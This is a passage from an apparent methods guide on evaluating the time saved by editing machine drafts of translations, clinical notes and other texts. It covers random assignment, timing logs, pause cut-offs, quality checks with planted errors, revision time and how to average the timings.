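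Vague instructions can reduce the time saved by post-editing, because editors may rewrite sentences that are correct but not to their taste. *What the Harm?* (2024), a study of gender in machine translation, asked for light editing partly to limit such changes. At the Swiss bank, screen recordings showed that the translators working into Italian made more stylistic changes than those working into French. One of the Italian translators was 8% slower with machine translation than without it, but produced work of above-average quality. This translator might have saved time if told to leave style alone, but the bank might not have wanted the resulting text.

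There is little direct evidence on pay, but the incentives are fairly clear. A flat fee or a rate per word rewards finishing early. An editor can do that by checking less, while a writer still has to produce every sentence, so this probably exaggerates the time saved by post-editing. Lai and colleagues paid $20 for a session they expected to last an hour, and participants spent an average of 34 minutes on the summaries. Hourly pay removes the reason to rush but lets editors spend the time they save on polishing, which makes the saving look smaller. Läubli and colleagues partly avoided this problem by allowing 60 minutes for each text, warning that it would probably be too short, and counting the words translated.

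Translators who expect the results to be used to justify lower pay for post-editing have a reason to edit slowly.

Participants can see whether they have a draft, but they needn't know its source. Lai and colleagues concealed whether a summary was written by a human or a machine, and the 2020 study of automatic post-editing concealed which kind of machine draft each group had. Concealing the source makes sense when comparing the drafts themselves, because participants who distrust machines might otherwise spend extra time checking and hide part of the saving, while those who trust them too much might check too little and exaggerate it. An employer deciding whether to buy a product should probably tell participants the source, because its staff will know it at work and will check the drafts accordingly.

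### When people refuse to work without a draft

Once people like a tool, they may not agree to work without it. In an experiment, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, had 57 software developers submit tasks from their own projects, then chose at random whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers declined to take part at all, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals.

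Developers who had also been in METR's earlier study took 18% less time on the remaining tasks with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Neither result was clearly distinguishable from no effect, and METR thinks both probably understate the benefit. A timing study would also understate the benefit if writers kept their most tedious reports out of it.

If writers withhold texts before assignment, the comparison is still fair for the texts they submitted, but it doesn't represent their whole workload. If they abandon texts after assignment because they didn't get a draft, the two conditions no longer contain similar texts. One developer in METR's experiment finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If writers tend to abandon long texts, the unaided texts they finish will be unusually quick to write, and drafts will seem to save less time than they do.

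If the evaluator chooses the texts instead of letting participants submit them, participants can't withhold any. METR is also considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and assigning each person to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Assigning people this way removes the temptation to hold back particular tasks, but it makes people more likely to refuse to take part, and more participants are needed to detect the same effect.

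### Random assignment and company records

Company records don't require recruiting volunteers and can be far larger than any experiment. One translation log covers 90 million words. But managers tend to send easier texts to post-editing, and those texts would have taken less time anyway.

Suppose a company handles 100 easy texts, which take 6 minutes each, and 100 hard ones, which take 12. Generated drafts make no difference to either time. Managers send 80 easy texts and 20 hard ones to post-editing and have the rest written unaided. The post-edited texts average 7.2 minutes and the others 10.8, so post-editing appears to reduce the time by 33%, although the whole difference comes from how the managers assigned the texts.

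Comparing texts of the same type and length would remove some of this error, but not the effect of a manager noticing that a particular report was badly organised, unless the manager recorded it. Random assignment balances the texts between the two conditions on average, even on differences that nobody recorded. In a small study the mix can still be uneven by chance, so it helps to pair similar texts and then toss a coin to decide which text in each pair goes to which condition.

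A company can build random assignment into its ordinary work. Managers choose texts for post-editing as usual, and the software then withholds the draft for a random one in ten. Comparing those texts with the rest shows how much time the drafts save on the kind of text the company post-edits.

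## Recording the time

Random assignment gives a fair comparison only if the evaluator can measure how long each text took, and no instrument records all of the work. The measured saving is still correct if the instrument misses the same share of the writing time as of the editing time. The shares often differ, because an editor reads more and types less than a writer, and most software records typing better than reading.

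### Stopwatches, observers and screen recordings

A stopwatch works with any program and even on paper. Writers can time themselves once they know when to start the watch and whether to stop it for a phone call. Their totals can include time spent reading a printed source or asking a colleague, which software wouldn't record. But people forget to press the button, and a total for the whole text doesn't show which parts were slow. Plitt and Masselot decided they couldn't rely on earlier productivity tests, partly because some had used self-reported times.

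An observer can note what the writer is doing at each moment, including reading and conversation. In *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022) warn that this is slow and expensive and can introduce bias. People may work differently when someone is watching. The cost also keeps samples small, which is why *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, a study of software that drafts notes from consultations, covered only nine clinicians. Those clinicians had to transfer each note into the health record by hand, a step an observer can time but a clock inside the drafting software might miss.

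Screen recordings show browser searches and scrolling through a source document without anyone having to sit beside the writer. When the page is still, though, they don't show whether the writer is reading it or has left the room. Someone also has to watch the recordings and classify what happens in them. *Measurement of clinical documentation burden among physicians and nurses*, a review, found 28 studies that timed documentation from computer logs, eight that used apps for noting activities, and only one that used video.

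### Keystroke logs and translation tools

Translation programs divide a text into segments, usually sentences. When Moran and Lewis (2011) wrote *Unobtrusive methods for low-cost manual evaluation of machine translation*, ordinary programs didn't show how long a translator spent on each segment or took to reject a machine draft. Moran and Lewis proposed recording these times in a full translation tool, so that researchers could collect them from paid work.

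Research software already logs the time spent on each segment. In the *DivEMT* experiment, the clock ran only while a sentence was open for editing. Translators were told not to plan a translation before opening the sentence, and to close it before doing anything unrelated. They could look up terms online with the sentence open, so that time counted. If translators don't follow these instructions, planning done beforehand isn't recorded and breaks taken with a sentence open count as work. The program used in *DivEMT* also records keystrokes but not mouse actions, as Scarton and colleagues point out, so an editor who rearranges text with the mouse can appear idle.

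Starting the timer at the first keystroke is a more serious error, because it leaves out the time an editor needs to read the source and the draft before changing anything. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* measured this initial pause separately for that reason. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) recorded both the pause and the total time for 15 professionals working from English into Czech. With one system's drafts, they took 6.45 seconds a word, including 2.31 before the first edit. Without a draft, they took 6 seconds, including 0.72 before the first edit. The drafts therefore added 7.5% to the time. Excluding the initial pauses would have reduced the times to 4.14 and 5.28 seconds, and made the same drafts appear to save 22%.

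Some logs leave out the pause before the first edit. Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, timed each note from the first edit to the last. By this measure, a doctor who reads a note for two minutes and then takes three seconds to delete a wrong word is recorded as spending three seconds on it. They also excluded 138,196 notes with no recorded editing time from their main analysis. Doctors may have accepted those notes unchanged, corrected them later in the health record or thrown them away, and the log doesn't show which.

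Work outside the program causes similar gaps. *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) analysed a translation company's log in which some values were wrong because translators had worked offline. The software also deleted idle periods of more than two minutes, even if the translator was reading a briefing.

### Health-record logs

Electronic health records keep a log of who viewed or changed each patient's file, mainly so that hospitals can audit access. Researchers can use these logs to study thousands of clinicians without observing anyone, but they first have to convert a list of time-stamped actions into minutes of work. If three minutes pass between two actions, the doctor may have been reading a note or may have walked away.

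The rules for such gaps differ widely. According to a 2022 correction to the review by Rule and colleagues, the record system Cerner counts time as active if logged actions are less than 45 seconds apart, or if there is enough typing, clicking or mouse movement within a minute. *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents* counted gaps of up to five minutes as active time. Three minutes of motionless reading would count as work under the five-minute rule but not under Cerner's. Of the 102 articles that Rule and colleagues reviewed, only eight reported checking whether their measures were accurate.

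One such check is to compare the log with an observer's notes. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* did this for 101 visits and found average differences of about a minute or less for events such as logging in. In individual visits, the two records often differed by a minute or two, which is a small error for a half-hour appointment but a large one for a note that takes three minutes to correct.

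The recorded time can also include time when the doctor is talking to the patient with the record open. The measures in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* didn't separate this time from active use. Counting it makes the percentage saving look too small, because a generated note doesn't shorten the conversation.

Combining instruments can fill some of the gaps. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* used observers to time doctors during their shifts, then used the health-record log to measure their work for up to 48 hours afterward. That later work would have been hard to observe, since doctors may do it at home in the evening.

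### The Autodesk test

Autodesk's products appear in up to twenty languages. To forecast the savings at the company, Plitt and Masselot trained a statistical translation system, the kind that neural networks later replaced, on everything Autodesk had translated up to the end of 2008. They then drew a random sample of the text sent for translation in 2009, leaving out sentences that closely matched something in the translation memory.

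Three translation agencies each supplied four translators, one each for French, Italian, German and Spanish. Autodesk didn't select the twelve for speed or experience and gave them simple instructions but no training. The test took two days and covered 144,648 source words. The translators worked in a purpose-built program that recorded the time and keystrokes for each sentence. They first translated without machine drafts, then corrected machine drafts of other texts. Because translation always came first, practice with the new program may have made post-editing look faster.

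Plitt and Masselot discarded the work of one translator, who had chosen not to correct misplaced formatting tags in the drafts. The other eleven all worked faster with drafts. Their throughput rose by 74% on average, with individual gains ranging from 20% to 131%, equivalent to time savings of 17% to 57%. Slower translators gained more, perhaps because the fast ones already worked efficiently. Chance may have exaggerated this pattern, since a translator who happened to have a bad first phase would look slow and then seem to gain a lot in the second.

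The program counted any gap of more than one second between keystrokes as a pause. Typing took up 19% of the time in translation and 10% in post-editing. For every 100 minutes of translating, the drafts saved about 13 of the 19 minutes of typing and 25 of the 81 minutes of pauses. They cut typing by a larger percentage but saved more time by reducing pauses, when translators read, think and look things up.

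A one-second threshold doesn't suit every typist. Bandaru, Carl and Ren (2026), in *Assessing Pause Thresholds for empirical Translation Process Research*, compare thresholds that adjust to each translator's speed. One of them is three times the translator's median gap before a new word. A pause then starts at 0.6 seconds for a translator whose median is 0.2 seconds and at 1.5 seconds for one whose median is 0.5, so a one-second gap would count as thinking for the first and ordinary typing for the second. In 478 sessions of translation from scratch, the gaps fell into three groups, which Bandaru and colleagues interpret as fluent typing, brief unintended hesitations and deliberate stops to think. The threshold affects how an evaluator divides the time between typing and thinking, but not the total.

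Autodesk's quality team reviewed random samples from ten of the translators without knowing which texts had started as machine drafts. They rated every text average or good and would have published them all. The reviewers marked errors in a larger share of the translated sentences than of the post-edited ones, which surprised Plitt and Masselot. Moran and Lewis suggest that the reviewers may have recognised the post-edited texts and left imperfect sentences alone because they didn't know where to start correcting them. Asking the reviewers to guess how each text had been produced would have tested this.

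The sentence-level timings also show how the saving depends on length. For sentences of up to 35 words, Plitt and Masselot fitted these lines, where x is the number of words:

post-editing time = 2.99x + 3.02 seconds

translation time = 4.64x + 12.16 seconds

| Sentence length | Post-editing | Translation | Time saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 18 seconds | 35 seconds | 49% |
| 20 words | 63 seconds | 105 seconds | 40% |

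A draft saves more seconds on the longer sentence but a larger percentage on the shorter one, because the equations include a fixed time per sentence of about 12 seconds for translating and 3 seconds for post-editing. A test on short menu labels might therefore show a larger percentage saving than a test on long paragraphs, even with equally good drafts.

The lines are approximate. They imply that the gain in words per hour is greatest for sentences of four or five words, but the curves that Plitt and Masselot fitted directly to throughput put the maximum at about 22 words.

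### Long pauses and breaks

All these results exclude sentences that took more than five minutes. These sentences made up 1.6% of the total but 22% of the recorded time, and some took up to three hours. Plitt and Masselot found nothing in the source text to explain the delays, so many were probably breaks.

Removing them was reasonable, but a rule that discards more than a fifth of the time can determine the result. Plitt and Masselot don't report how much of the discarded time came from each phase. Suppose the remaining sentences took 80 hours to translate and 45 to post-edit, a saving of 44%. The discarded time would then be about 35 hours. If translators had actually spent all of it post-editing, both totals would be 80 hours and the drafts would have saved no time. If they had spent all of it translating, the saving would be 61%. Both cases are extreme, but the published figures don't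 rule out a smaller error in either direction.

A fixed limit also affects translation and post-editing differently. According to the fitted lines, a 35-word sentence takes 175 seconds to translate and 108 to post-edit. If both take twice as long as usual, the translation exceeds the five-minute limit and is removed, while the post-edit stays well under it. The rule tends to remove more of the difficult work from the unaided baseline, which makes the saving look too small. For a five-word sentence, the limit is so loose that a four-minute interruption, such as a phone call, would remain in the data.

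A long pause counts as work if the person is still dealing with the text, for example by checking a dose, reading a contract or asking the client what a phrase means, but as a break if they are answering unrelated email. Both can look the same in a keystroke log, so the evaluator needs other evidence, such as a pause button or a screen recording. Instructions alone aren't enough, since Zouhar and colleagues asked translators to take breaks only between documents yet recorded times as high as 1,482 seconds for a single word.

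They capped the time before the first edit at ten seconds a word instead of deleting the affected sentences. This keeps those sentences in the comparison but also shortens the recorded time for any genuine research that exceeds the cap. They warn that the choice of filter had a significant effect on their results. *DivEMT* used a much looser limit of 45 minutes a sentence, to allow for extensive searching and thinking. When 17 sentences exceeded it in Arabic or Vietnamese, the researchers removed those sentences from every language and condition. This discarded about 4% of the data but kept the texts the same across the comparison.

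No single cut-off is right for every kind of writing, so an evaluator should choose a main one before seeing the results and also report the saving under several others. It is better to apply the cut-off to individual gaps than to whole sentences, because a sentence can take a long time without containing any long gap. Here is an invented example for a set of reports:

| Gaps removed | Unaided | With drafts | Time saving |
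|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2 minutes | 300 minutes | 210 minutes | 30% |
| Over 5 minutes | 320 minutes | 260 minutes | 19% |
| None | 360 minutes | 300 minutes | 17% |

*QE4PE* removed pauses over five minutes, but its findings didn't depend on that choice. In this example the savings depend heavily on the rule, because gaps of between two and five minutes account for 20 minutes of the writing and 50 of the editing. If the editors spent those gaps checking the drafts against their sources, the 30% figure leaves out work that the drafts created. If they were taking breaks, 30% is closer to the truth. Screen recordings of even a few of these gaps would help the evaluator tell which it was.

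## Checking that the finished texts are equally good

Even an exact record of the time doesn't show whether an editor checked a draft and found it correct or barely read it. In Lijo's example, the analyst who skipped the checking seemed to save more time but left two wrong figures in the brief. A time saving counts in a draft's favour only if the finished text is as good as the one the writer would have produced without the draft.

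### Errors that editors leave in

Editors miss many errors, even in short texts on subjects they know well. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary-care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from patients. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor dealt with all four.

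In a survey, 90% of the doctors nevertheless called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use, so asking only for their opinions would have revealed little about the errors. The doctors may have checked less carefully than usual because no real patient would read the replies. Every message came with a draft, so the simulation doesn't show how many mistakes the same doctors would have made writing replies themselves.

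Over-reliance, or trusting a draft more than its accuracy warrants, may become more common as drafts read better. In *BlAInded by Fluency*, Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026) asked twelve master's students to correct a French translation of a 594-word British newspaper editorial. Six students received a draft that GPT-5 produced when simply asked to translate. The other six received a draft it produced when also asked for varied vocabulary and natural French sentence structures. Two experienced translators had marked 31 errors in the plain draft and 24 in the more fluent one.

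The students left 49% of the errors (about 15) untouched in the plain draft and 71% (about 17) in the fluent draft, although the fluent draft had started with seven fewer errors. In one sentence of the fluent draft, "European populations" had become a French phrase for public opinion, and three of the six students didn't notice that "European" was missing.

Students with the fluent draft also made about a quarter fewer edits, so a timing study might well have found them faster. With only six students in each group, some of the difference in missed errors could come from which students received which draft. But the high overall rate of missed errors isn't unusual. Scourneau and De Faria Pires cite a 2022 study by Volkart and colleagues in which students left about half of the machine's errors in place.

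Drafts can also influence wording that isn't wrong. A 2025 study by Schumacher found that students' post-edited texts had a narrower vocabulary than their translations from scratch and followed the sentence structure of the source more closely. Other studies of this effect have had conflicting results. In the GPT-5 experiment, editing removed the measurable difference in sentence structure between the two drafts, but the texts edited from the more varied draft still had the more varied vocabulary. Counting errors would not reveal this kind of influence, which matters in a newspaper editorial but hardly at all in a consultation note.

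### A written standard and blind rating

Giving writers and editors the same written standard can keep the two sets of texts comparable. The standard should name the reader and the purpose, because an instruction such as "correct the text" leaves each editor to decide when to stop. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, told editors to make French translations of scientific abstracts clear, understandable and acceptable for publication in a French-language journal.

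People can follow the same instruction and still produce texts of different quality. Minder and colleagues compared versions of language technology abstracts by specialists in that field with versions by a group of translators, linguists and translation students. The researchers started each text at 100 and deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, scaling the deductions to 100 words of the source. A major error in a 150-word abstract therefore lowers the score by 3.3 points. The machine drafts averaged 62, the specialists' versions 87 and the other group's versions 78.

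The translators left 131 of the machine's errors untouched, and the specialists left 68. The specialists probably had an advantage beyond their general knowledge, because Minder and colleagues had encouraged them to edit their own publications. Both groups also introduced errors into passages that had been correct, the specialists 33 times and the translators 26 times. An evaluator who checks only whether editors fixed the draft's errors would miss these new ones.

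Raters therefore need to judge the finished texts from both conditions without knowing which began as drafts. They also need the source, since a fluent sentence with a missing fact can look perfect by itself. An automatic score may not be an adequate substitute for human ratings. When Minder and colleagues used COMET, a program that estimates translation quality, the average score rose by less than one point after editing, while the human scores rose by 16 and 26 points.

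A small study can easily miss a real difference in quality, so finding no significant difference between the two sets doesn't show that they are equally good. It is better to decide in advance how much worse the edited texts could be and still be acceptable, and then to rate enough texts to rule out a larger difference.

For serious errors, this can take a very large number of texts. If a share r of texts contains a harmful error, the chance of finding none in n texts is

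(1 − r)ⁿ

If 14% of texts contained a harmful error, raters checking 20 texts would still find none about 5% of the time. Finding none in 20 texts is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 14%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 texts without a harmful error.

### Planted errors

The evaluator plants errors in some of the drafts so that rare mistakes become common enough to count. This means changing a dose, removing a "not" or swapping two names before the test, then counting how many of these errors the editors left in.

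The result also allows a rough estimate of how many genuine errors remain. Suppose editors correct 60% of the planted errors and also correct 12 genuine ones. If they notice both kinds equally often, the drafts contained about 12/0.6 = 20 genuine errors, of which about 8 remain. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors, such as a crude change of number, are easier to notice than the genuine ones.

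Editors who know about the planted errors will probably check more carefully than they would at work. Correcting these errors also takes time that the original drafts wouldn't have required, so it is safer to leave the altered texts out of the time comparison. Before anyone uses the texts, the evaluator has to remove any planted errors the editors missed.

*QE4PE* planted errors in a test of whether highlighting suspicious words helps translators. It involved 42 professionals working from English into Italian or Dutch. Six edited the texts beforehand to provide one set of highlights, 24 did the main editing and 12 rated the results. The texts were biomedical abstracts and social media posts that an open translation model had translated. Three translators in each language worked with each of four kinds of highlighting:

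- no highlights;
- words that at least two of the three earlier translators had changed;
- words that a program trained on human error annotations had flagged;
- words about which the translation model itself was uncertain.

The researchers planted 13 critical errors in the drafts, including reversed statements, swapped numbers and wrong acronyms. The raters separately marked errors in a random sample of 148 segments. The counts below are averages for the three translators in each group.

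| Highlighting | Planted errors edited | Major errors in the Italian sample | Major errors in the Dutch sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft before editing | – | 55 | 39 |
| None | 44% | 19 | 24 |
| Earlier translators' changes | 63% | 6 | 32 |
| Trained program | 60% | 28 | 30 |
| Model's uncertainty | 60% | 42 | 18 |

Without highlights, the professionals left more than half of the planted errors alone. None of the six changed any of three wrong acronyms in one document, and only one dealt with a pair of swapped numbers. Highlights based on the model's uncertainty covered all 13 planted errors in both languages, yet the translators who saw them left 40% of the errors in place.

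It isn't clear how much of the improvement in catching planted errors came from the highlights. Translators whose highlights marked the words that earlier translators had changed corrected one of the wrong acronyms more than half the time, even though it wasn't highlighted for them. Nobody in the group without highlights corrected it, so some of the difference may come from who was in each group.

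The error counts in the wider sample are less consistent. Texts edited with highlights based on the model's uncertainty had the most major errors in Italian and the fewest in Dutch. The raters' overall scores improved substantially after editing, with little difference between the kinds of highlighting. Using only planted errors, or only overall scores, would have given a simpler but less accurate picture.

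No kind of highlighting made translators consistently faster, and editing speed depended more on the individual translator than on the highlighting. The researchers also had everyone edit a further set of documents without highlights. Of the translators who had worked with highlights, two-thirds were slower with them than without on biomedical texts, by up to a factor of two. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster with them, by up to a factor of three. Translators may need to look up a highlighted medical term, while they can fix a clumsy phrase in a post quickly. However, the two rounds used different documents, which could explain some of the change.

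Highlights led Italian translators to edit more of the text (12% to 16%, compared with 5% without highlights) and Dutch translators to edit less (9% to 11%, compared with 14%). Most translators said the highlights hadn't influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

The faster translators improved the drafts about as much as the slower ones did, so high speed is not in itself a sign of careless editing.

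All the translators in *QE4PE* corrected machine drafts, including those who saw no highlights, so the study compares ways of presenting a draft. It can't show whether the drafts saved time, or whether the same people would have made fewer serious errors translating from scratch. Planted errors aren't enough to compare errors with and without a draft, because a writer without a draft never sees them, so the evaluator still has to rate the unaided texts.

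### Adding the time needed for repairs

If the two sets of texts differ in quality, a second person can bring both up to the same standard, and the evaluator can add that person's time to the post-editing time. Translation companies often have a second person revise each text anyway.

Zouhar and colleagues included this step in their English–Czech experiment. After 15 translators had edited drafts or translated from scratch, 17 other professionals revised the results. They were told to correct mistranslations, inaccuracies and errors of grammar or style, but not to impose their own preferences. In this table, M08, M09 and M11 are three of the experiment's 13 translation systems, and the times are in seconds per word.

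| Starting point | First stage | Revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 6.00 | 3.37 | 9.37 |
| M09 draft | 5.41 | 4.41 | 9.82 |
| M08 draft | 4.10 | 2.12 | 6.22 |
| M11 draft | 8.01 | 2.34 | 10.35 |

With M09's drafts, the first stage took 10% less time than translating from scratch. But the revisers then spent an extra second on each word, and the whole job took 5% longer. For a 1,000-word document, the translator would save about 10 minutes and the reviser would spend about 17 more. A company that timed only its translators would conclude that M09 was saving it money.

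Including revision time can also increase the measured saving. M08's drafts saved 32% of the time in the first stage and 34% overall, because the resulting texts were also quicker to revise. Averaged across all 13 systems, the drafts saved about 3% of the time without revision and 2% with it. The figures for single systems are uncertain because each is based on eight documents edited by eight different people, so one slow editor or reviser could change them noticeably.

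Revision time reflects only the faults that revisers notice and decide to fix. Zouhar and colleagues also gave the revisers some of M11's unedited drafts, mixed in with the other texts. The revisers marked more serious errors in these than in any other set, but changed much less of the text than the first group of translators had when editing M11's drafts. This may be partly because they were told to correct only true errors. They may also have expected a text that someone had already checked. To find out whether revision makes the texts equally good, the evaluator can plant errors for the revisers too, or have a third person rate a sample afterwards.

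### Evidence that drafts can improve the text

Machine drafts don't necessarily lower quality. They may supply a technical term that the writer would have guessed at, or a detail that a tired writer would have skipped. In *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, Green, Heer and Manning (2013) hired 48 freelance translators, 16 each for Arabic, French and German. Each translated some English sentences unaided and corrected Google Translate's versions of others. Crowd workers then compared the translations of each sentence in pairs, choosing the better one or marking them as equal.

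In all three languages, post-editing was faster and the crowd workers ranked the post-edited translations higher, though the difference in quality was less statistically certain for German. The post-edited texts were also closer to the machine's version than the unaided translations were, so a draft can influence a translator without making the result worse.

The conditions may have favoured the drafts. Translators worked sentence by sentence and couldn't see the whole document or return to a sentence after submitting it. This probably did more harm to the unaided translations, because a translator who starts from nothing would normally polish the text at the end. The raters weren't professional translators and may have given too much weight to fluency. Green and colleagues note that some earlier studies had found better quality with post-editing and others had found worse.

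Autodesk's blind reviewers also marked fewer of the post-edited sentences as wrong. In the Czech experiment, revisers scored each error from 0 (neutral) to 3 (critical), and the total per sentence averaged 0.61 for texts translated from scratch, compared with 0.51 across all the texts. These studies used older systems, whose mistakes were often easy to see. Current models make fewer mistakes, but the students' results with GPT-5 suggest that the remaining ones can be harder to notice. Evaluators therefore can't assume that either change in quality will occur with a new system.

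### When time and quality move in opposite directions

If drafts make the work faster but the texts worse, the evaluator can often have a second person repair the texts, and the saving is real if some of it remains after the repair time is counted. But some texts, usually including doctors' replies to patients, go straight to their readers. For these, the evaluator has to ask how much time the drafts save for each additional serious error.

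Let ed be the share of finished texts with a serious error when people start from drafts, and ew the share when they write unaided. With Tw as the unaided time and T as the expected time with a draft, the time saved per additional error is

c = (Tw − T)/(ed − ew)

Suppose drafts save a doctor one minute per reply. One draft in 20 contains a serious error, and the doctor misses two-thirds of these, as in the simulation, so 3.3% of the replies go out with an error. If only 1% of the doctor's own replies contain one, then

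c = 1/(0.033 − 0.01) ≈ 43 minutes

The drafts are worth using only if saving 43 minutes of work makes up for one additional error. Correcting a wrong appointment time might take five minutes, but a wrong dose could cause harm that no amount of saved time would justify.

The same calculation applies to the business consultants in the experiment that Lijo re-examined. On the task that GPT-4 handled badly, consultants using the model took 18% less time, but their share of wrong answers rose from 15.5% to 29%. For each additional wrong answer, they saved about 1.3 times the time the task took without the model (0.18/0.135). If redoing the task were enough to fix a wrong answer, using GPT-4 would still have saved a little time. But someone would first have to find the wrong answers, and checking every answer could easily take up the rest of the time saved.

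Drafts can also make the work slower but the texts better. Translators took 34% longer with M11's drafts than when translating from scratch, but the average error score of their texts was 0.28 instead of 0.61. A client who publishes translations without revision might be willing to pay for the extra two seconds per word. A client who has every text revised has less reason to, because the total time including revision was still 10% longer with M11, and revision should remove much of the difference in quality.

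If people who edit a draft produce better texts but also spend longer on them, the extra time alone could explain the improvement. An evaluator can test this by giving the unaided writers the same extra time. If their texts become just as good, the improvement came from the time rather than the draft.

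## Analysing the timings

Even when the timings are complete and the finished texts are equally good, the same timings can give quite different estimates of the time saved, depending on how the evaluator averages them. The consultation-note study by Moramarco and colleagues is small enough to work through in full.

Three doctors each listened to three mock consultations. After each one, they wrote the history and examination part of the note unaided, then edited three drafts of it in random order. Two of the drafts came from summarisation models that the researchers trained on 800 real consultations. The third was written by the doctor who conducted the consultation, but the researchers told the editors that all three were generated. The times, in minutes and seconds, come from screen recordings.

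| Doctor | Consultation | Unaided | Model A | Model B | Human draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr A | 1 | 2:14 | 1:26 | 0:55 | 1:03 |
| Dr A | 2 | 4:02 | 0:38 | 1:04 | 0:50 |
| Dr A | 3 | 4:17 | 1:59 | 2:15 | 0:45 |
| Dr B | 1 | 4:02 | 4:30 | 4:16 | 2:44 |
| Dr B | 2 | 3:19 | 2:31 | 2:51 | 1:43 |
| Dr B | 3 | 4:21 | 4:04 | 3:32 | 4:17 |
| Dr C | 1 | 3:51 | 1:43 | 2:35 | 1:45 |
| Dr C | 2 | 2:26 | 1:10 | 1:16 | 0:42 |
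| Dr C | 3 | 3:53 | – | – | – |
| Total of complete rows | | 28:32 | 18:01 | 18:44 | 13:49 |

Editing took longer than writing in only two of the 24 comparisons, both of them Dr B's in the first consultation.

### Three answers for model A

The simplest summary divides one total time by the other and subtracts the result from 1. For model A, the eight complete rows total 1,081 and 1,712 seconds, so the saving is 1 − 1,081/1,712, or 37%. The same calculation gives 34% for model B and 52% for the human draft.

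Totals give slow notes more weight than quick ones. To count every note equally, the evaluator can divide editing time by writing time in each row. For model A, these ratios run from 0.16 (Dr A, consultation 2) to 1.12 (Dr B, consultation 1). Their geometric mean, the eighth root of their product, is 0.546, a time saving of 45%.

The arithmetic mean of the ratios is 0.62, a saving of 38%, but the answer changes if the evaluator inverts the ratios. Writing time divided by editing time averages 2.21, a throughput gain of 121%, or a time saving of 55%. The geometric mean gives a saving of 45% either way. *How not to lie with statistics*, an article about computer benchmarks, recommends the geometric mean for this kind of data. According to its abstract, arithmetic means of results expressed relative to a baseline lead to mistaken conclusions.

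Using 45% in a budget would overstate the saving. The doctors spent 28 minutes 32 seconds writing and would have saved 10 minutes 31 seconds, or 37%, by editing model A's drafts instead. A manager who applied the 45% to the same notes would expect to save almost 13 minutes. Total time is the right summary for estimating how many hours a workload will take. The geometric mean describes the typical proportional reduction in the time a note takes, and is more useful for comparing systems or testing whether drafts help at all.

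Neither figure describes any of the doctors particularly well. Model A's drafts saved Dr A 62% of the time, Dr B 5% and Dr C 54%. Moramarco and colleagues describe Dr A as writing terse notes and editing only when something was substantially wrong, and Dr B as meticulous. The omissions they reported fit this description, with Dr A finding an average of 0.67 major omissions per model A draft and Dr B finding 3.67. But Dr C found 3.33 and still saved more than half the time, so strictness about omissions can't fully explain the difference. The average also doesn't show that a clinic full of doctors like Dr B would gain very little from model A.

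### Averaging speeds

Reporting speed instead of time introduces another choice. Here are two invented translation jobs of 1,000 words each:

| | Unaided | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Contract | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Average words per hour | 500 | 625 |
| Average hours per 1,000 words | 2 | 2.5 |

The drafts make the translator 25% faster when measured in words per hour, but add 25% to the time when measured in hours per thousand words. The geometric mean of the two time ratios, 0.5 and 2, is 1, so by that measure the drafts make no difference.

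The translator spends five hours with drafts instead of four, and the average of hours per thousand words reflects this increase only because the jobs are the same length. If the manual had 3,000 words, the two jobs would take eight hours unaided and seven with drafts, a saving of 12.5%, yet neither average in the table would change. Dividing total words by total hours avoids the problem.

The increase in median speed can also differ from the median speed-up. In the *DivEMT* experiment, translators into Arabic had a median speed of 13.1 words a minute unaided and 16.3 with drafts from the weaker of two systems, an increase of 24%, but the median speed-up was only 10%. For Italian, the median speed rose by 77%, while the median speed-up was higher, at 95%. A reader who sees "median productivity gain" in a report needs to know which calculation produced it.

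### The blank row

Dr C's third row is blank because Dr C discarded a generated draft in frustration. The study doesn't identify the draft, but Model A's is the most likely candidate because Dr C gave it the lowest possible score for coherence, the only such score in the study.

Leaving the row out ignores the draft that Dr C discarded. Under the discard formula, model A's time includes at least the 3 minutes 53 seconds that Dr C spent writing. Including the row raises the totals to 1,945 seconds for writing without drafts and 1,314 seconds with them, which reduces model A's saving from 37% to 32%. If Dr C also spent a minute reading the draft before giving up, the saving is 29%.

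The opposite guess is that the abandoned draft was model B's, and that Dr C would have edited model A's at the same rate as in the other two consultations. Model A's saving is then 39%. With one of the nine rows blank, the saving could therefore be anywhere between 29% and 39%, before allowing for chance.

Missing times bias the results most when the draft is the reason they are missing. In post-editing, these are cases where the draft failed, so ignoring them makes the drafts look better than they are. In METR's experiment with software developers, the missing cases were probably successes, because developers held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up greatly. An evaluator should report the number of missing times in each condition and the reasons for them, then fill them in under assumptions unfavourable to each condition in turn.

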